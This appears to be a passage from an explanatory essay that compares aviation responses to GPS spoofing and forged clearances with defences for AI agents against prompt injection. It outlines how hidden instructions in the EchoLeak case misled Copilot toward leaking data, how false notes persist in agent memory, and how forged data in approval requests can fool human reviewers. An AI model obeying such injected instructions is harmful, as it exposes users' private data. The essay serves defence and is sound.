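A fatal crash in New Mexico in May 2026 happened while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* notes that the preliminary accident report does not establish how much the jamming contributed.

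Pilots and controllers also exchange some clearances by text message. GAO, the US government's auditor, warns in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that an attacker could forge these messages, for example to cancel a flight's clearance. A forged clearance is closer to instruction injection than a false position is, because it tells the pilot what to do. The pilot can still ask the controller to confirm it by voice.

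Crews also shouldn't trust satellite navigation again too soon. AVweb reports an FAA warning that effects can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area, and CANSO explains that some systems can't fully recover in flight. For instance, if spoofing has changed the aircraft's clock, ground computers may keep rejecting its messages because their timestamps are wrong. This helps explain why some of the transatlantic flights affected over the Black Sea still had degraded navigation when they reached the ocean.

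Pilots should report interference to controllers at once and file a written report after landing. The FAA relies on these reports because it does not continuously monitor for all such threats and can investigate only after somebody reports a problem, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. Officials blamed budget constraints for the gap in monitoring. CANSO adds that crews have no standard wording for reporting interference or an emergency climb, so they describe the same event differently.

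### The advice for AI agents

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit what a successful attack on an agent could do, for example by withholding powerful tools from a model while it processes an outsider's email.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a more specific rule, based on what some security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is most likely to leak private data if it has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. For high-risk work, the operator can remove one of the three. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot needed all three. If Copilot had been unable to send anything outside the company, the hidden instructions could still have misled it, but the attacker would not have received the data.

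OpenAI gives similar advice to people using its browser agent. It suggests keeping the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require, giving it narrow instructions and reading confirmation requests carefully. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation before actions that have serious consequences or can't be undone. It sees promise in granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards.

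Most of this advice deals with limiting damage. Aviation's procedures describe more fully what to do once someone suspects an input is false. The equivalents below are inferences.

| Aviation procedure | Equivalent for an agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for signs of spoofing | Compare important facts with a record that outsiders can't edit | A false sentence may look completely normal |
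| Stop using the suspect receiver | Remove the suspect page or email and everything derived from it | The agent's software may not have recorded what depended on it |
| Use beacons, radar or the view outside | Use an internal register or contact a known person | Many facts have no such source |
| Wait before trusting the system again | Clear saved notes and restart the task from trusted data | Other agents may already have copied the false data |

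The last row is important because false information in an agent's memory can keep influencing it long after the original source is gone, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. Deleting the false kettle review would not be enough if the agent had already saved a note that the kettle was out of production. The operator would also have to find and delete the note, which is practical only if the software recorded where the note came from.

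### When an agent has nothing to fall back on

An aircraft that loses satellite navigation usually has several other ways to find its position. An agent researching an obscure product may have only the open web, where a stranger could have written every page it finds. Reading those pages more carefully won't give the agent an independent source.

But an agent can stop and tell its user that it couldn't verify a claim, whereas a pilot who distrusts every instrument still has to land. The operator should therefore treat "not verified" as an acceptable result. If the software counts it as a failed task, developers will have a reason to make the agent guess.

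Agents can also take steps that someone can reverse. An agent could prepare a payment for release the next morning or save a new version of a file without deleting the old one. This gives a person time to find a mistake, as controllers had time to correct the aircraft that turned the wrong way after takeoff during spoofing in April 2024. Reversible steps do little to protect secrets, because nobody can take back a password once an attacker has read it. Secrets need limits on access and sending instead.

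Companies may also lose fallbacks they already have. CANSO reports a long-term trend for aviation software to rely more on satellite navigation, even in systems meant as backups. Similarly, a company that gives its purchasing to an agent could, after a few years, have no employee who knows the suppliers well enough to notice a strange invoice.

### Confirmation by someone who sees the same false data

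Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer can tell whether an action is right. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some users may click through approval requests without reading them, which would create only an illusion of oversight. But even an attentive reviewer may approve a wrong action if the request repeats the forged data that misled the agent, as requests did in Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents. Their study didn't measure how often people would approve such requests.

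The Washington alerts show that a useful second check draws on a separate source. The cockpit display could not have exposed the false aircraft, because it showed only what TCAS had accepted. The pilots had to look out of the window and ask a controller with radar. For an invoice, the approval screen could show the account number from the email next to the one in the company's own records. If the company has no number on record, the screen should indicate that.
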